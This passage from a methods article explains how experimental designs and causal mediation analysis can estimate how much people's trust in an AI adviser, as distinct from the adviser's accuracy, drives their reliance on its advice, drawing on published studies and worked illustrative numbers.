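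| Parallel encouragement | Replaces the setting of trust in the parallel design with a random nudge up or down | A range for the indirect effect, including among people whose trust the nudge changes | The nudge works only through trust and never moves it the wrong way |
| Crossover encouragement | Nudges some people, chosen at random, back towards their first level of trust when they use the second adviser | The average indirect effect among people who respond to the nudge | The crossover assumptions, and the nudge never pushes trust away from its first level |

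In the parallel design, the researcher subtracts the direct effect in the second group from the total effect in the first. If the researcher could set everyone's trust to 5, the switch rates in the imagined experiment would be 0.40 and 0.58. The direct effect would be 0.18, and the indirect effect would be the remaining 0.02 of the total. The assumption about direct effects has to hold for each person, but the data can only show whether it holds on average.

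The crossover design is more direct. Someone who rated her trust in the 60% adviser at 5 would then use the 90% adviser while her trust stayed at 5, a combination that researchers never observe in an ordinary experiment. But nobody can set a person's trust to 5, and experience with one adviser will probably affect how she treats the next. These two designs suit mediators that an experimenter controls completely. In Imai and colleagues' example, the mediator is a job applicant's qualifications, which a researcher can keep the same on a résumé while changing the name.

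The encouragement designs are more realistic for trust, but they give less information. Imai and colleagues simulated a population to match an experiment on immigration news, in which the mediator was anxiety and the outcome was opposition to immigration, both recorded as yes or no. One of the two true indirect effects was 0.301. Without assumptions about interaction, the data could narrow it down only this far:

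| Design | Possible indirect effects |
|---|---|
| Only the news story randomized | −0.175 to 0.825 |
| Parallel | 0.090 to 0.693 |
| Parallel encouragement | 0.026 to 0.718 |

The parallel and encouragement designs show that this effect is positive but give little information about its size. When researchers randomize only the treatment, and the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the range of possible effects always includes zero.

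### Experiments that varied accuracy and what people heard about it

None of the experiments on AI advice described here fully carried out one of these designs, but several varied a system's accuracy and its description separately. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. They gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. In the first experiment, 1,994 people either read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, or got no figure. To avoid deceiving them, the researchers built four models that had those accuracies but made identical predictions for the 40 cases in the study.

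Before people got any feedback, the stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switch rates and 4.9% of the variation in reported trust. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. In the second half, these figures fell to 1.4% and 0.8%.

In another of their experiments, 1,042 people were told that a model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, with every combination tested. Everyone then saw the same advice on the last 20 cases. People whose model had a better record switched to this advice more often and reported more trust, so the quality of the later advice can't explain the difference. But participants rated their trust only in a survey at the end, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of the effect passed through trust.

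A researcher could extend this experiment by also randomizing the accuracy of the later advice. Some people would then form their opinion of a weak model but unknowingly receive advice from a strong one. This comes close to the missing combination, in which people get the better adviser but trust it as much as they would the weaker one. However, people may also learn from the record when to follow the advice.

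Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, crossed real and stated accuracy with 50 people in each group. Participants judged whether photographs of faces were real, and a sentence above each image told them how often the AI was right. In two of the groups the sentence was false. The figures show how often people agreed with the AI:

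| Real accuracy | Stated accuracy 60% | Stated accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 65.4% |

On average, the higher stated accuracy raised agreement by 3.5 points and the higher real accuracy raised it by 6.2. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 7.1 points for the effect of stated accuracy, so that effect could be zero.

Part of the effect of real accuracy would appear even if everyone ignored the AI, because more accurate advice would match people's own answers more often. People in the wider study were right about 56% of the time without AI, so a 30-point rise in the AI's accuracy would add about 4 points of agreement in this way. The effect of the statement doesn't have this problem, because the statement didn't change the advice. However, Boyd and colleagues treated agreement as a sign of trust and didn't ask people how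 much they trusted the AI, so their experiment can't provide a *b* either.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with help from an AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and only some of them were told its true accuracy. Giving the true figure avoids deception, but it means researchers can't give people the same message about a good system and a bad one. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) randomly assigned people to an AI with 54% or 89% accuracy and varied how confident it appeared from one statement to the next. That design is better suited to studying trust in a single judgement than trust in the system.

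### Can a message change reliance without changing trust?

Messages about accuracy are risky instruments because they can change people's choices without changing their trust. Someone who reads that an adviser is right 90% of the time can conclude that she should follow it, however she feels about it. Suppose the message in the imagined experiment added 0.02 to the switch rate through trust and another 0.04 through this kind of reasoning. The switch rate would rise by 0.06, and the researcher would calculate a *b* of 0.03 instead of 0.01. A message that sounded like advertising might instead make people check the advice more carefully, and the calculated *b* would then be too small.

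The results from Yin and colleagues suggest that this is a real problem. In the first half of their main experiment, if stated accuracy affected switching only through trust, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust would have to raise switching by about 1.1 standard deviations. An effect that large would produce more variation in switching than was observed, unless other influences offset it. Stated accuracy may therefore have affected switching in other ways, or the ratings may understate its effect on trust, because people gave their first-half trust ratings only after seeing the model's record.

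Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also varied a model's stated accuracy. Stated accuracy explained 3.5% of the variation in reported trust but only 0.8% of the variation in switching. The same calculation gives about 0.5 standard deviations of switching per standard deviation of trust, less than half the earlier figure. The model's confidence explained 11.1% of the variation in how accurate people believed it to be and almost none of the variation in reported trust, so a cue can evidently change perceived trustworthiness without changing the trust rating.

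Even if a message affects reliance only through trust, the trust it creates may differ from trust built through experience. Someone who has watched an adviser succeed 50 times may keep following it after an error, while someone who has only read praise of it may stop at once. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers using a decision aid, found that different ways of describing the aid's uncertainty did not affect trust and reliance uniformly.

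Researchers can partly answer these objections by using several different kinds of message. One could describe the developer's reputation, another could quote praise from colleagues, and a third could report test results. If the first two gave a *b* of about 0.01 and the third gave 0.04, the test results would probably be affecting reliance by another route. Agreement between the messages would be reassuring only if they were unlikely to share the same fault. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges in Statistics* that the assumptions that allow causal conclusions are by nature untestable and depend on knowledge of the subject.

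### A more modest target

Researchers can also try to estimate the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of the better adviser when everyone's trust is fixed at the same level. Unlike the natural direct effect, it involves only conditions that an experimenter could in principle create.

A researcher could approximate the controlled direct effect by showing everyone the same description of the adviser and withholding the correct answers, so that people have little chance to learn which adviser they have. Suppose average trust is then 6 with both advisers, and the switch rates are 0.41 and 0.59. The controlled direct effect is about 0.18, compared with a total effect of 0.20 when people get feedback.

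The difference of 0.02 includes both the pure indirect effect and any interaction between trust and the adviser, and this design can't separate them. Feedback also teaches people which kinds of advice to follow, so withholding it removes more than differences in trust. Some people may still notice the adviser's quality without feedback, and the design wouldn't fully fix their trust.

*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends a related approach called implicit-mediation analysis. Researchers compare versions of a treatment whose differences should affect one mechanism more than another, without including a measured mediator in a regression. The chatbot experiment did something similar by randomly giving only some students feedback, but the feedback could have changed both their trust and their knowledge of the chatbot's record.

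### Using differences between people as an instrument

When no suitable message exists, researchers can sometimes use a characteristic measured before the experiment. *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability* (Small, 2018) develops this method, which relies on the treatment changing the mediator more in some people than in others.

Suppose the better adviser raises trust by 3 points among people with experience of AI and by 1 point among novices, and that the two groups are the same size. It raises the switch rate by 0.21 in the experienced group and by 0.19 among novices. The experienced group therefore gains 2 more points of trust and 0.02 more switching, so *b* is 0.02 / 2 = 0.01. The indirect effect is 0.03 in the experienced group and 0.01 among novices, which leaves a direct effect of 0.18 in both.

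This works only if the adviser's effect on trust differs with experience, while the average direct effect and the average effect of a point of trust are the same in both groups. Among people with the same adviser and experience, a person's level of trust must also be unrelated to how strongly trust affects their reliance. The condition on the direct effect is doubtful for AI advice, because people whose trust follows accuracy closely may also be better at judging each recommendation. If the direct effect were 0.20 for experienced people and 0.16 for novices, the total effects would be 0.23 and 0.17, and the method would give a *b* of 0.03.

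The method also costs a lot of precision. Small applied it to a trial of depression care with 297 older patients, using their earlier use of antidepressants to estimate how much taking the drugs changed their depression scores:

| Method | Estimated effect of antidepressants | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −1.02 | −3.40 to 1.36 |
| Baseline traits as instruments | −2.87 | −8.89 to 3.15 |

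The second interval is two and a half times as wide as the first, so matching the precision of the first would take about six times as many people. The second interval is this wide even though the traits were strong instruments by the usual test. When Small allowed the two effects to vary modestly with the traits, the estimate ranged from −2.87 to 5.33, so its sign depended on the assumption that the effects do not vary.

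### Why reacting to low trust does not randomize it

Some experiments change what an AI does when a person reports low or high trust in it. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, one group saw explanations supporting the AI's answer only when their trust was below 5 out of 10. When their trust was that low, they rejected correct advice 13–31% less often than a group that never saw explanations. Explanations of why the AI might be wrong, shown when trust was above 8, reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10–23%.

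These comparisons are evidence that adapting to trust can help people decide, because the researchers randomly assigned the rule for showing explanations. They did not randomly assign trust, so comparing people whose trust is 4 with people whose trust is 9 still has the usual confounders. An explanation also gives people information about the case, which can change their answer without changing their trust in the AI.

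The rule can make the groups less comparable over time. If an explanation raises someone's trust above the threshold, her later decisions no longer count as low-trust ones, so the remaining low-trust cases come increasingly from people whom explanations did not persuade. Comparing only the first time each person's trust falls below 5 would avoid this, because both groups have had the same treatment until then. That would give a better estimate of the effect of explanations at low trust, but would still not estimate the effect of trust itself.

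### What a sound report states

Readers can judge a claim about mediation only if the researchers report enough about the design and the assumptions. A sound report includes:

- A causal diagram that shows which arrows the researchers assume are absent, such as an arrow from a message straight to reliance, and which of those assumptions random assignment supports.
- The wording and timing of every trust rating, and the decisions that each rating is supposed to explain.
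- Reliance on right and wrong advice separately. For someone who is right 70% of the time alone, the 60% adviser is wrong in 61% of disagreements, so a message that makes her switch more often may mostly lead her into errors.
- Estimates and intervals for both the direct and the indirect effect, whether or not they are significant. If the study uses an instrument, readers also need its effect on trust, because a weak effect makes *b* unreliable.
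- A sensitivity analysis suited to the design. For a random message, this shows how much the message would have to change reliance by other routes to alter the conclusion. In the imagined experiment, the regression's *b* of 0.04 could be right only if the message had also lowered the switch rate by 0.06 without changing trust.
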